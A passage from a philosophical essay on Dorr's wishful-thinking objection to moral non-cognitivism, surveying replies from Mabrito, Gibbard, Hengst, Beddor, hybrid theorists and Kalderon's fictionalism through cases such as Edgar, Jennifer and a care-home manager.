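| Edgar, if non-cognitivism is true | No | Yes |
| Christie | Yes | No |

Christie is a hypothetical person defined only by a description. She acquires justification for some belief, and her cognitive states or evidence have changed, but she has not come to accept anything that entails the belief and has no new evidence for it. If such a person were possible, the entailment constraint would be false. Mabrito thinks the description is inconsistent, because a change in her beliefs could justify a new belief only by giving her premises or evidence for it.

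As Guan reports the argument, Dorr's supporters then have to combine the two principles and say that Christie needs either a change in her cognitive states that leads her to accept claims that entail the conclusion, or new evidence for the conclusion. This combined principle still counts Edgar as irrational. But the cases of Rachel and Jennifer don't support it any better than they support the entailment constraint alone, so Dorr needs another argument for it. Mabrito concludes that until Dorr provides one, a non-cognitivist who has solved the Frege-Geach problem faces no new threat here.

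Christie may be possible after all. Suppose she is going to a wedding with sixty guests and has never thought about their birthdays. She calculates that the chance of at least two people in a group that size sharing a birthday is over 99 per cent, and comes to believe that two of the guests do. She has no new empirical evidence, and nothing she accepts entails her belief, since the guests might all have different birthdays. Mabrito could call her calculation evidence, but then he would be using the word in the broad sense, and it would again be unclear whether a desire-like attitude can count as evidence.

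A bigger limitation is that the entailment constraint gives only a necessary condition for acquiring justification, not a sufficient one. Even Jennifer satisfies it if it is taken literally, because she comes to accept that she will get the promotion, and that claim entails itself. Mabrito presumably means other claims that the person has good reason to accept. If so, a non-cognitivist has to explain what would be a good reason to accept "lying is wrong", and why that reason should also support a conclusion about the afterlife.

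Patterson applies his distinction between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them to the entailment constraint. If the constraint is about having good reasons, he finds it plausible but irrelevant, since nobody denies that there are reasons for Edgar's conclusion. This reply seems too quick, because Dorr argues that non-cognitivists can't explain how Edgar has any. If the constraint is about basing, Patterson thinks it is false. A detective who suspects the butler out of dislike may put together clues he has had for weeks and base his suspicion on them. His belief then becomes justified, although he has no new premises or evidence.

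Mabrito could deal with the detective case by allowing people to start using premises and evidence they already had. Patterson's underlying objection is that desire-like states are the wrong kind of thing to base a belief on. He concludes that philosophers were too quick to dismiss Dorr's problem. But he doesn't argue at length that desire-like states can never justify a belief, which is the argument Mabrito would want from Dorr's supporters.

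### Worlds paired with plans

Gibbard's theory shows in more detail how a value could help settle a question of fact. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) describes beliefs about what people ought to do as states of planning, or restrictions on such states. To explain how these combine with factual beliefs, he imagines someone who has made up her mind about everything. As Morton puts it in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, she has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every possible contingency. We can represent each such state as a pair consisting of a possible world and a complete plan.

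Real people are undecided about most things, so we can represent a person's state of mind by the set of pairs of world and plan she has not ruled out. When the care-home manager learns that the bridge is closed, she rules out every pair in which the bridge is open, whatever the plan. When she decides that they must not leave anyone behind, she rules out every pair whose plan allows it, whatever the world. Someone who accepts a mixed conditional rules out certain combinations of world and plan.

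In Edgar's case, we can treat thinking that lying is wrong as ruling out the plans that permit lying, and ignore everything else. This leaves four kinds of pair. When his teachers tell him that if lying is wrong, liars will be punished, he hasn't ruled out any of them.

| World | Plan | After he accepts the conditional | After he also accepts that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars are punished | Forbids lying | Remains | Remains |
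| Liars are punished | Permits lying | Remains | Ruled out |
| Liars are not punished | Forbids lying | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Liars are not punished | Permits lying | Remains | Ruled out |

Edgar's second change of mind was only about what to do, but it left no pairs in which liars go unpunished. The model also lets us answer Schroeder's question about how a single state could conflict with a combination of disapproval and belief. Accepting the conditional means ruling out the third row, which is the combination of forbidding lying and thinking that liars will not be punished.

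It is less clear that the model justifies Edgar's conclusion. Gibbard holds that a person is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every complete state she could reach without changing her mind. Edgar is committed to the punishment in this sense, but he could instead give up a premise. Gibbard also says modus ponens is crucial to the meaning of "if", but he states the rule as a restriction that one ought not to accept a conditional and its first part while rejecting the second. This restriction doesn't determine which of his attitudes Edgar should change.

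Morton doubts that complete states are a good guide to what real people should think. He has no opinion on whether the next Canadian prime minister will be a woman, and he knows it. To reach a complete state without changing his mind, he would have to form an opinion and go on believing that he doesn't have one. If we exclude such peculiar states, everyone in a complete state will believe that her opinions are complete, and on Gibbard's principle we should all believe this about ourselves now. Edgar's inference doesn't involve beliefs about his own opinions, so this difficulty doesn't make it invalid. But the difficulty suggests that the pairs are more useful for showing which attitudes are consistent than for showing how to reason well.

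The model also leaves out a person's grounds. Suppose Edgar had started out certain that lying is fine. He would have ruled out the first and third rows, and so counted as accepting the conditional even if he had never met his teachers. If that certainty were his only ground for the conditional, he should give the conditional up when he changes his mind about lying. But the set of remaining pairs would be the same if he had also learned the conditional from good teachers.

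We can even fill in the table with obviously wishful reasoning. Suppose Jennifer has seen a flat that she could afford only if she got the promotion. She accepts that if buying the flat is the right thing to do, she will get the promotion, because it would be foolish to buy it otherwise. Then she sees the flat again, falls in love with it and decides that buying it is the right thing to do. She has now ruled out both buying without a promotion and not buying, so the only pairs left are ones in which her firm promotes her.

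Jennifer ruled out buying the flat without a promotion because of what she could afford, not because she knew anything about her firm's intentions. So she should have found out about the promotion before deciding on the flat. Her mistake was to use her decision about the flat to settle whether she would get the promotion.

Suppose Edgar's teachers told him that God keeps a list of the acts He punishes, and that every wrong act is on it. In Gibbard's model, Edgar accepts this by rejecting every pair of a world and a plan in which the plan rules out an act that is missing from God's list in that world. Purely factual evidence could not justify this by itself, because evidence against a world counts against every pair that contains it, whatever the plan.

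Edgar could make sure that everything on his list is on God's in two ways. He could check God's list before adding anything to his own, but then he should have waited before adding lying, just as Jennifer should have waited to decide on the flat. Or he could do what he in fact does, which is to add lying because of a book and conclude that it must be on God's list too. He then needs some reason to expect God's list to include what he has just added to his own.

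A cognitivist can say that both lists are meant to record which acts are really wrong, so if God makes no mistakes and Edgar has thought carefully, they should agree about lying. Non-cognitivists may want to say this too. Schroeder notes that Blackburn developed a theory much like earlier non-cognitivism, but on which moral sentences can be true or false. But if Edgar only expresses another of his attitudes when he calls his list correct, it's hard to see how that would give him more reason to expect God to share it.

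On Gibbard's view, to call a belief warranted is, roughly, to express a plan to have that belief in certain circumstances. He thinks that we are warranted in believing in natural selection and that Hume would not have been, which means that he plans to believe in it given our evidence but not given Hume's. Similarly, someone who thinks that Edgar's conclusion is warranted plans to believe in the punishment if she is ever in Edgar's position. Dorr could accept this account and plan, if non-cognitivism is true, not to believe in the punishment in that position. The two would still have to argue about which plan is better.

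### Can an expressed attitude be a reason?

Long thinks that Dorr was too generous to non-cognitivists, because wishful thinkers at least have reasons, even if they are bad ones. If someone asks why you expect your proposal to be accepted, "I hope it will be" is a terrible reason, but "Hooray for my proposal!" isn't a reason at all and makes no sense as an answer.

According to Long, non-cognitivism puts Edgar in the second position. When someone asks him why he believes that liars will be punished, he says that lying is wrong. If this only expresses an attitude, it is like answering "Boo to lying!" But Edgar's answer does make sense, whether or not it is a good reason, so Long concludes that non-cognitivism is false. He thinks this problem, too, would remain even if the Frege-Geach problem were solved.

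The comparison with booing seems unfair once we grant that solution, because "lying is wrong" can follow "if" and be a premise in a valid argument. Nobody can say "if boo to lying, then liars will be punished". A non-cognitivist can say that this difference is why Edgar's answer makes sense.

Someone can also seem to give a reason by expressing an attitude that may not be a belief. If a guest asks why she should expect a free bed tonight, her host may reply, "I'll sleep on the sofa." Perhaps he has only just decided to, so he is expressing an intention rather than reporting one. His reply still makes sense and gives the guest a good reason. Cognitivists about intention will say that the host has also expressed a belief, so the example won't persuade everyone. The reply gives a good reason because the host's intention affects who will be in the bed, whereas Edgar's disapproval has no effect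 on the afterlife. So the example counts against Long's general claim about expressed attitudes but doesn't show that Edgar's reason is a good one.

Guan thinks Budolfson's and Mabrito's replies give non-cognitivists more work. If Mabrito is right, solving the Frege-Geach problem takes epistemology as well as the philosophy of language. If Budolfson is right, non-cognitivists must also show that desire-like attitudes can serve as information in human thinking, which Guan regards as partly a question for empirical sciences such as neuroscience. Non-cognitivism was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such difficult theoretical questions, so it becomes less plausible if it has to answer them.

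The epistemological demand seems fair, but the empirical one seems less so. Neuroscientists might discover that disapproval of lying affects people's beliefs about the afterlife, but that would not show that those beliefs are reasonable. Jennifer's desire for a promotion also affected her beliefs without making them reasonable.

Non-cognitivists have not yet agreed on a solution to the Frege-Geach problem either. Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, criticize hybrid theories, which explain the logic of moral judgments by the factual beliefs they contain. They object that, on the hybrid theorists' own view, either the factual belief or the moral judgment can be true without the other. They suggest explaining what it is to think that two moral sentences are inconsistent, rather than what it is for them to be inconsistent. A similar account might explain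 what Edgar is doing when he thinks that his premises imply that liars will be punished. A non-cognitivist would still need to explain why he may believe that conclusion.

### Basing a belief on a desire-like state

Hengst holds that people may sometimes base factual beliefs partly on desire-like states, an option Schroeder thought deserved more attention. Hengst denies that forming beliefs this way is wishful thinking.

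Hengst compares three men who have all learned from reliable teachers that if God exists, Jesus has risen from the dead. Bertrand comes to believe in God for no reason, Anselm because he has witnessed a miracle, and Pascal because he thinks believers will be better off. All three then infer that Jesus has risen. Hengst thinks that only Anselm has a proper reason for this conclusion. Bertrand has no reason to believe the premise that God exists, so he has none to pass on to the conclusion. Pascal's reason concerns the benefits of believing in God, not whether God exists.

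Philosophers call a reason like Pascal's the wrong kind of reason for a belief. The right kind bears on whether the belief is true. Desire-like attitudes can also have the right kind of reasons, which bear on whether something is worth wanting, doing or avoiding. For example, the danger of hungry sharks is the right kind of reason to be afraid of swimming in front of them.

Hengst then argues that one fact can be the right kind of reason for either sort of attitude. A slippery cliff edge is a reason to believe that walking there is dangerous and also a reason to fear falling. If cognitivists are right, the harm that lies do is a reason to believe that lying is wrong, and if non-cognitivists are right, it is a reason to disapprove of lying. So Edgar may have the right kind of reason for his moral premise on either theory. Hengst concludes that if Edgar also has the right kind of reason for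 the conditional, and rationality requires people who accept the premises to make the inference, then Edgar has the right kind of reason to believe that liars will be punished.

This differs from believing what one wants to be true. In Hengst's example, someone wants to avoid catching the coronavirus because it may kill her. The danger gives her an excellent reason to want this, but no reason to believe that she won't catch it. According to Hengst, this is because no rule of rationality connects wanting something with believing it. Edgar would be incoherent if he kept both his premises and rejected the conclusion, but someone can coherently want to stay healthy while expecting to fall ill.

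But some bad reasoning also starts from attitudes that are rationally connected with a belief. Hengst discusses a complicated example about a man and his life insurance, but a simpler case shows the difficulty. A student intends to pass an exam and believes that she can pass only if she studies, but she doesn't intend to study. She could make these incoherent attitudes coherent by deciding that she can pass without studying, but that would be wishful thinking, even if she has excellent reasons for wanting to pass and for not wanting to study.

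Hengst replies that a rule of rationality might let people restore coherence in only one direction. The student may form an intention to study because of her other attitudes, but she may not drop her belief about what the exam requires. He takes this idea from Broome and admits that his sketch of it is rough.

It is hard for Hengst to say which directions of inference are permissible without relying on Dorr's principle. Suppose Edgar's teachers had instead told him that if liars will not be punished, lying is not wrong. He could still conclude from the wrongness of lying that liars will be punished. This seems just as reasonable as the original inference, although it runs backwards through the conditional. Hengst must then explain why Edgar may reason backwards when the student may not. One natural answer is that the student would be changing a factual belief to suit her intentions, but a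 non-cognitivist who gives this answer will find it hard to defend Edgar.

Jennifer's flat raises another problem for Hengst. The flat is sunny and close to her office, which are the right kind of reasons to favour buying it. She also has a good reason to accept that if buying it is right, she will get the promotion. Yet the flat's being sunny isn't even a weak reason to expect a promotion. Hengst could reply that his account assumes nothing outweighs her reasons for buying, and that she has a strong reason against it because she may not be able to pay, but this doesn't explain why the flat's being sunny gives her no reason at all to expect a promotion.

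Cognitivists have to account for this case too. Suppose Jennifer's credence that she will get the promotion is 0.5, and she is certain buying would be wrong without it. Before she visits the flat, her credence that buying would be right if she were promoted is 0.4, and afterwards it is 0.9. Her credence that buying is right rises from 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, but her credence that she will get the promotion stays at 0.5. The visit gave her a reason to accept a premise but no reason to accept the conclusion, even if all her attitudes are beliefs.

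So reasons don't always carry over from the premises of a valid argument to its conclusion, and Hengst needs a further condition to exclude the cases where they don't. A cognitivist might say that the rightness of buying the flat depends on the promotion, whereas God's punishment of liars depends on whether lying is wrong. Non-cognitivists would have to explain in their own terms how a fact about the afterlife could depend on whether lying is wrong.

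Hengst also offers a simpler case of basing a belief on a desire-like state. A driver intends to stop at a red light because it would be dangerous not to. If someone asks why she believes she will stop, she can answer that she intends to. Hengst admits that the example relies on the disputed rule that people should believe they will do what they intend, and that this rule may apply only to what is up to them.

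The marathon runner's case shows why philosophers dispute the rule. The driver's case is less controversial because the driver, unlike the runner, also has good ordinary evidence that she will do what she intends. At most, then, the example shows that a person's intentions can support beliefs about her own actions.

Hengst leaves open what would count as a good reason for accepting a mixed conditional. He suggests that it must somehow depend on the reasons for the conditional's two parts, but those reasons will normally be of different kinds. This matters in the care-home manager's most difficult case, where she has an unusual opinion about risking the driver's life and only her colleague's word that the man at the depot always does the right thing. On Hengst's view, she can expect the bus if she has good reasons for both premises, a verdict that Enoch and Lenman could not explain.

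But if non-cognitivism is true, the colleague was expressing his own attitudes when he praised the man at the depot. The manager can learn from him only that the man acts in ways the colleague approves of. If she has reason to think her colleague would share her unusual opinion about the driver, she can expect the bus, but then she is relying on evidence about what other people think, much as Enoch proposed. If she has no idea what her colleague would say about the driver, it is difficult to see how she could infer what a stranger will do from her own conviction.

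## Whether an attitude with a belief's role is a belief

A non-cognitivist who defends Edgar has to let his disapproval of lying do much of what a belief does. It has to serve as a premise, combine with what his teachers told him and support a conclusion about the afterlife. Budolfson and Mabrito think it can, provided that someone solves the Frege-Geach problem. But the more it can do, the harder it is to say why it is not simply a belief. We can put the worry as an argument:

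1. What kind of attitude a state is depends on what it does.
2. Edgar's acceptance that lying is wrong can support factual conclusions, gives way to contrary evidence, and can be justified or unjustified.
3. A state like that does what a belief does.
4. So Edgar's acceptance that lying is wrong is a belief.

If the argument works, either non-cognitivists can't defend Edgar's inference and Dorr is right, or they can defend it and Edgar has a moral belief, which non-cognitivism denies.

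### What a belief does

In *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations*, Beddor describes the usual way of spelling out the first premise. A state's functional role consists of what normally causes it and what it normally causes. If it appears to a woman that it is raining, she will be inclined to believe it, and if she believes it, she will treat it as true when deciding what to wear. Wanting rain has a different role, because it inclines her to make it rain if she could, rather than to act as if it were already raining.

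Some philosophers would reject this premise because they define belief partly by a standard it ought to meet. Beddor counts Anscombe among those who take direction of fit to concern whether a state ought to match the world, rather than what the state does. On this view, two states might have the same effects although only one of them would be faulty if it failed to match the world. Beddor also mentions Nishi Shah and David Velleman's proposal that several attitudes of acceptance have similar roles, and that treating one of them as a belief is partly a matter of taking a desire-like attitude towards it. This doesn't help non-cognitivists much, because Shah and Velleman still think that a state's role can prevent it from being a belief, and that a desire's role does so.

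The claim about evidence in the second premise is harder to assess. Desires respond to reasons, but not to evidence about whether they will come true. In Beddor's example, a bad review may put someone off a play, but learning that tickets are scarce and she probably won't get one may make her want to go even more. Moral judgments seem different. If Jane thinks that the United States should impose sanctions on some country, and then accepts new evidence that it shouldn't, we expect her to be at least somewhat inclined to change her mind.

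A non-cognitivist can reply that plans also change in response to evidence. People who plan to go to a shop drop the plan when they learn that the shop is closed. But such a plan responds to evidence only because it rests on a belief about the shop. To have evidence for a moral claim itself, Jane would need something that bears on whether sanctions are right, not just on what they would do. One might define evidence for a claim as whatever should raise a person's credence in it. Beddor objects that non-cognitivists can't use this definition to explain what moral judgments are, because a credence that sanctions are right is already a moral attitude of the kind they are trying to explain.

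The third premise is the weakest as it stands, since a state can share several features with belief without being a belief. Beddor points out that a supposition can be true or false, but that nobody counts a supposition as knowledge. Edgar's acceptance that lying is wrong also seems to make him less willing to lie, which his beliefs about the weather don't do. His acceptance may be a single state that plays much of a belief's role and much of a desire's.

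Many non-cognitivists are now willing to call such a state a belief. Beddor compares the word "belief" to "jade", which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related strategy that distinguishes minimal beliefs from robust ones. A minimal belief is any state of mind that people express by asserting a sentence, whereas a robust belief must represent something. Moral judgments would then be beliefs only in the minimal sense.

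This strategy raises the question of what non-cognitivists still deny. James Dreier answers that a realist about morality uses moral properties to explain how people think and talk, while an anti-realist uses how people think and talk to explain why we speak of moral properties at all. If Dreier is right, a non-cognitivist can call Edgar's state a belief and still disagree with a realist about something important. But she can't answer Dorr by calling it a belief. The care-home manager's belief that the bridge is closed is a good guide to other facts connected with the closure because the closure helps to explain why she has it. A minimal belief need not have any such connection with the facts.

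### Why nobody knows a thirst

Beddor's own challenge to non-cognitivists concerns what the second premise says about justification. We can ask whether someone's belief is justified and whether it amounts to knowledge, but neither question makes sense when asked about her thirst. She may know that she wants a drink, but the want itself isn't knowledge.

Moral judgments are like beliefs in this respect. People say "You knew you shouldn't have done that", and under the M'Naghten rule, a legal test of insanity, a defendant's criminal liability can depend on whether he knew that what he did was wrong. The natural explanation is that a state's functional role determines whether we can assess it this way, and that beliefs have the right role and desires don't. But non-cognitivists usually say that moral judgments have a role much more like a desire's, so their view seems to imply that nobody can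 know that stealing is wrong.

Dorr asks whether it is rational to draw a particular conclusion from a moral premise, whereas Beddor asks why moral judgments can be assessed as rational or irrational at all. An answer to one question may not answer the other. For example, Enoch tried to justify Edgar's conclusion by appealing to Edgar's knowledge that he disapproves of lying. Even if that worked, it would not explain how the disapproval itself could be justified in the way a belief can.

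Some desires seem irrational because of the beliefs behind them. Beddor imagines someone who wants to drink pond sludge because she irrationally believes it will make her a better philosopher. But a desire based on knowledge isn't itself knowledge, as when someone wants to see a play because she knows she will enjoy it. And the justification of basic moral judgments doesn't seem to come from other beliefs, since a person can be justified in thinking that pain is bad without deriving it from anything else.

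Plans and preferences have the same problem as desires. If Jane plans to go to a party because she has good reason to think her friends will be there, we might call her plan rational, but we wouldn't call it knowledge. This is also a problem for Hengst, who argued that desire-like attitudes can have the right kind of reasons, as fear of hungry sharks does. A fear can be reasonable without being knowledge, so having the right kind of reason doesn't explain how anyone knows that lying is wrong.

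Another possible reply, similar to Gibbard's account of warrant, is that calling a belief justified expresses an attitude towards it. Beddor grants this for the sake of argument and asks why people take that attitude towards beliefs but never towards headaches or thirst. That question is hard to answer without appealing again to the different roles of these states.

### A belief that depends on a desire

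To solve this, Beddor accepts that moral beliefs have the same role as other beliefs, but says that people have them in virtue of their desire-like attitudes. He calls this view grounding noncognitivism. Grounding is a non-causal kind of dependence. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, but Socrates didn't cause it, and he is not a set. Similarly, a certain moral attitude that Jane has towards giving to charity might ground her belief that it is good. The belief could be knowledge even though the attitude could not.

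Beddor has to explain how an attitude could give rise to a belief in this way. He starts from Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans, but replaces the plans with moral perspectives, which rank acts and outcomes. "Giving to charity is good" is true at a pair if the perspective ranks giving highly in that world. "Grass is green" is true at a pair if grass is green in that world, whatever the perspective. He then adapts a definition by Robert Stalnaker, on which belief and desire are connected dispositions to act. In slightly simplified form, it says:

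*A person believes a claim if and only if she acts so as to fulfil her desires in every world in which her attitudes are as they actually are, and the claim and her other beliefs are true relative to her moral perspective.*

For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes it will rain takes an umbrella. In worlds where it rains, this is a way of fulfilling her desire.

Suppose that Jane morally favours giving to charity. Her attitudes are the same in all the worlds that the definition covers, so "giving to charity is good" is true relative to her perspective in all of them. Adding this claim to her other beliefs therefore doesn't exclude any worlds, so by the definition she believes it. If she doesn't favour giving, the claim is false relative to her perspective in all these worlds, and she can't believe it, at least if her beliefs could all be true together. So Jane has the moral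 belief if and only if she has the moral attitude.

This definition is neat, but it has a worse version of a problem in Gibbard's model. In that model, Edgar would have accepted his conditional without any teachers if he had been certain that lying is fine. Suppose the conditional means only that either lying is not wrong or liars will be punished. On Beddor's definition, Edgar then counts as believing it as long as he doesn't yet disapprove of lying, because it is true relative to his perspective in every world the definition covers. Once he disapproves of lying, the conditional is true only in worlds where liars are punished, so he counts as believing it if and only if he already counts as believing that liars will be punished. The definition leaves out the most important part of the story, in which Edgar gets the conditional from his teachers, keeps it when he comes to disapprove of lying,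 and reasons from it to a new conclusion.

Beddor says that his definition shows only one way the view might work and may be too simple. A better account of conditionals might avoid the trouble. The general idea of grounding could also give non-cognitivists a new answer to Dorr, who assumed that only Edgar's desire-like attitudes changed. On Beddor's view, Edgar also gained a belief, so his cognitive states changed too.

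But this answer would not be enough. To explain why thirst doesn't produce moral beliefs, Beddor considers saying that every desire grounds some belief about what would be good, though not always morally good. Jennifer would then have gained the belief that her promotion would be good for her when she began to want it, but she still had no reason to expect it. So even if Edgar gained a belief by coming to disapprove of lying, we would need to know why his belief is a better guide to the afterlife than Jennifer's is to her firm. Beddor suggests that moral beliefs, like others, are justified when there is enough evidence for them, but he leaves open exactly what would count as evidence for a moral claim.

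### The Humean theory of motivation

Non-cognitivists often argue for their view from what moves people to act. According to the Humean theory of motivation, a motive always includes a desire, often together with a belief about how to satisfy it, so a belief alone can't move anyone to act. The care-home manager believes that a resident is still upstairs, but she goes up only because she also wants everyone to get out. A burglar with the same belief but without that desire might leave by the back door.

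Eggers, in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, quotes a modern version of the argument from Russ Shafer-Landau. The first premise is that anyone who sincerely judges an action right is necessarily motivated, at least a little, to do it. The second is that beliefs by themselves neither motivate people nor produce any state that does. The conclusion is that moral judgments are not beliefs.

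Both premises are controversial. It seems possible to agree that stealing is wrong and be completely indifferent to it, but the first premise rules this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many philosophers therefore defend a weaker claim, for example that moral judgments motivate rational people. The weaker claim allows someone to make the judgment without being motivated, so the judgment might be a belief after all. Other critics reject the Humean theory and say that a belief about what is right can motivate a person without a separate desire.

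Dorr's objection bears on this argument. In *Second Thoughts about "Wishful Thinking" (and Non-Cognitivism)* (2019), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Mark van Roojen argues that Dorr was right to ask for more than a solution to the Frege-Geach problem. Like Schroeder, he thinks that logic doesn't settle whether Edgar should accept the conclusion or give up a premise, and that this may depend on Edgar's evidence. Non-cognitivists therefore have to explain how a desire-like attitude can fit a person's evidence well or badly.

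Van Roojen thinks they can reasonably hope to do so, but that success would weaken the Humean argument for their view. The argument relies on a sharp division between beliefs, which respond to evidence but don't motivate, and desires, which motivate but don't respond to evidence in the same way. If a non-cognitivist shows that Edgar's disapproval of lying can be well supported by evidence, can support a factual belief, and makes him less willing to lie, she has described a state that responds to evidence as beliefs do and motivates as desires do. A cognitivist can say that this is what he means by a moral belief, and it is no longer clear how she could reply that beliefs don't motivate.

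A moral judgment could have both directions of fit by responding to different facts in different ways. Someone might object that when one sees an open door, a single state can't both give way, like a belief that the door is shut, and persist, like a desire to shut it. But that example involves only one fact. If the manager learns that someone has been left behind, she will still think that they must leave nobody behind, and that judgment will probably move her to go back. She might change her mind, though, if she learned that going back would kill the driver.

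Giving up the Humean argument wouldn't refute non-cognitivism. Some people also accept the view because they can't see how wrongness could be a property in the natural world, and non-cognitivists don't have to explain how it could be. But a non-cognitivist who gave up the argument would lose one of her main reasons for denying that moral judgments are beliefs, and her account would already have made them look more like beliefs.

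### Judgments with a belief inside them

Even if the Humean argument succeeds, it shows only that a moral judgment can't consist of belief alone. The judgment could still combine a belief with a desire-like attitude. Michael Ridge developed such a hybrid theory. In the version Beddor describes, someone who thinks an act is good believes that a certain adviser would approve of it, and also approves of that adviser. We can suppose that someone who thinks an act is wrong believes that the adviser would condemn it.

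At first sight this makes Edgar's inference ordinary. He believes that his adviser would condemn lying, and that if she would, liars will be punished, so he concludes that liars will be punished. His approval of the adviser is part of his moral judgment, but he doesn't need it for the inference.

Whether this works depends on how the book changed his mind. Suppose Edgar has always approved of an adviser who is well informed and cares only about people's happiness. He thought she would permit lying, but the book persuades him that lies do more harm than he realised, so he now believes she would condemn it. This is a new factual belief, and his inference is rational if his teachers were right to link her opinion to the afterlife.

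Suppose instead that the book leads him to approve of a different adviser, who cares about honesty for its own sake. He has always believed that she would condemn lying, so only his approval has changed. He may already have had good reason to think that if she would condemn lying, liars will be punished. In that case, he could have worked out long ago that they will be. If he had no such reason, he still has none. Either way, his change of approval gives him no new reason to believe in the punishment, and Dorr's problem returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that on Ridge's view the factual content of a person's moral judgments can change as her attitudes do. In Edgar's case, the conditional he learned at school would be about the adviser he approved of then, not the new one.

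The teachers' statements present a similar difficulty. If the teachers approve of a third adviser, what they told Edgar was about her, so it doesn't follow that the afterlife depends on what his own adviser thinks. Hybrid theorists have to explain how people with different advisers learn facts from one another's moral statements. Schroeder is among those who doubt that hybrid theorists can explain this.

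Beddor raises a further objection using a character called Vic, who values suffering. On a simple hybrid view, Vic's judgment that torture is good consists of a belief that torture causes suffering and a desire to do whatever causes suffering. The belief is true, and he may well know it, but he surely doesn't know that torture is good. The same problem arises for Ridge, since Vic might approve of a cruel adviser and know that she would approve of torture. So a moral judgment doesn't simply inherit its status as knowledge from the belief it contains, and Beddor thinks that hybrid theorists still need to explain how the desire affects that status.

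Vic's case also affects what a hybrid theorist can say about Edgar. Suppose a reliable teacher tells Vic that if torture is good, torturers will be rewarded in the afterlife. Vic shouldn't conclude that they will be. But if the teacher's remark is about Vic's own adviser, Vic has two well-founded factual beliefs that imply that they will. A hybrid theorist can avoid this by saying that the remark is about someone else's adviser, but then she has to say the same about what Edgar's teachers told him, unless they happen to share Edgar's adviser.

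Other hybrid theories avoid these shifts. David Copp and Daniel Boisvert compare moral words to slurs. On a common view, a speaker who uses a slur says that a person belongs to a certain group and also expresses contempt for that group. Similarly, everyone who calls something "wrong" might attribute the same property to it and also express disapproval. Edgar and his teachers would then be talking about the same thing, and he could come to think that lying is wrong only by coming to believe that it has that property. His inference would be rational if that belief was justified.

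The drawback is that the view now looks much like cognitivism with disapproval added. It also makes some moral disagreements hard to describe. If "wrong" attributed the property of causing unhappiness, anyone who thought that some happy lies are wrong would be making a factual mistake or contradicting herself. Non-cognitivists have long relied on the argument that people who understand moral words can doubt any such definition. Hybrid theorists who include a factual part in the meaning make that argument harder to use.

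### Moral sentences as a kind of fiction

Kalderon thinks philosophers have confused separate claims about minds and about language. He holds that accepting a moral sentence is not believing it, even though the sentence represents the world as containing rightness and wrongness. On this view, which he calls moral fictionalism, "Lying is wrong" means exactly what a realist thinks it means, but people who say it use it to convey an attitude, much as a novelist can use a sentence about a detective without asserting that the detective exists.

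This makes the Frege-Geach problem much easier. Since "lying is wrong" has the same factual content on its own as it does after "if", the premises of Edgar's argument imply its conclusion in the ordinary way. But that implication doesn't settle whether the inference is reasonable. Matti Eklund asked Kalderon to explain how the attitudes people convey with the premises could give them good reason to accept what they convey with the conclusion.

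Kalderon's answer depends on what he thinks moral acceptance is. Someone who accepts that lying is wrong tends to notice certain features of her situation, and they strike her as reasons not to lie. These reasons seem to apply to everyone, whether or not anyone accepts them. Reasons to lie become less noticeable, or seem not to count, and she may feel entitled to demand that others agree. Kalderon thinks the attitude consists in these patterns of attention and appearance, rather than in a hidden feeling that causes them.

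He applies this account to the argument about teaching a little brother to lie. Someone who accepts the "if" premise tends to respond in this way to teaching her brother to lie whenever she responds the same way to lying, and she endorses that tendency. So when she comes to accept that lying is wrong, it is reasonable for her to take the same attitude towards teaching her brother to lie.

Kalderon doesn't apply the account to Edgar, whose conclusion is an ordinary belief. The obvious extension would be that whenever Edgar has the moral attitude towards lying, he tends to believe that liars will be punished, and he endorses this tendency. That wouldn't give him evidence for the belief. A football fan who, out of loyalty, expects his team to win also has a tendency that he endorses, and it gives him no evidence about the match. Edgar's premises do imply that liars will be punished, but that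 doesn't help either. Someone engrossed in a novel in which a king is murdered in York in 1300 knows that the chronicles would mention such a murder. She can infer that they mention it in the world of the novel, but she shouldn't expect real chronicles to mention it.

On this extension, Edgar's inference is valid but irrational, and a fictionalist would have to defend that verdict as Bugeja does. She could avoid it by saying that when lying appears to Edgar to be wrong, he is entitled to believe that it is, just as someone who seems to see rain is entitled to believe that it is raining. She might be drawn to this reply because much of Kalderon's description of moral acceptance concerns how things appear. But Edgar would then be reasoning from a moral belief, and his inference would be rational for the reason that cognitivists give.

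Revolutionary fictionalists don't face this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes their view, which Richard Joyce defends, from Kalderon's. Its defenders think that people now have moral beliefs but ought to replace them with something more like make-believe. They can agree with Dorr that Edgar reasons well, given that he believes both premises. Once he had replaced his moral beliefs, he would have to stop drawing factual conclusions from the thought that lying is wrong. Likewise, the care-home manager could still expect a second bus if she knew what the man at the depot thinks about leaving people behind, but she couldn't base that expectation on the thoughts that he always does the right thing and that sending the bus is right.

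## Rules that keep accepted premises from distorting beliefs

Anyone who plans from thoughts she does not believe has to decide which of her conclusions she may believe. The care-home manager faces this with her three-hour figure, and would face it with her moral convictions too if they are desire-like attitudes. Four rules might help her. One of them, separation, is standard in decision theory, and the other three are reconstructed from remarks in the literature.

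| Rule | Statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | If a conclusion rests on a premise that a person merely accepts, she may accept the conclusion in that context but not believe it | Reconstruction from Bratman's and Cohen's accounts of acceptance |
| Separation | What a person prefers plays no part in fixing what she thinks probable | Expected utility theory |
| Insulation | A change of values alone never rules out a possible world | Reconstruction from Dorr's principle and Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans |
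| Rechecking | A person may reason from a mixed conditional, but must check it again when she changes her mind about the value claim in it | Reconstruction from a remark of Schroeder's |

### Containment

Containment applies when someone's only grounds for a conclusion are reasoning that uses a merely accepted premise. It stops the manager from believing the residents will arrive at three, and the builder from telling her bank to expect a shortfall.

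The manager can still learn something from her calculation. She may believe that if the trip takes three hours, they will arrive at three, because this doesn't depend on how long the trip will actually take. She may also be fairly confident that the oxygen will last, but that confidence rests on her real estimate of the drive, not on the assumption that led her to pack the cylinders. Her credence that the drive will take three hours or more is 0.1, so her credence that three hours' worth is enough should be about 0.9.

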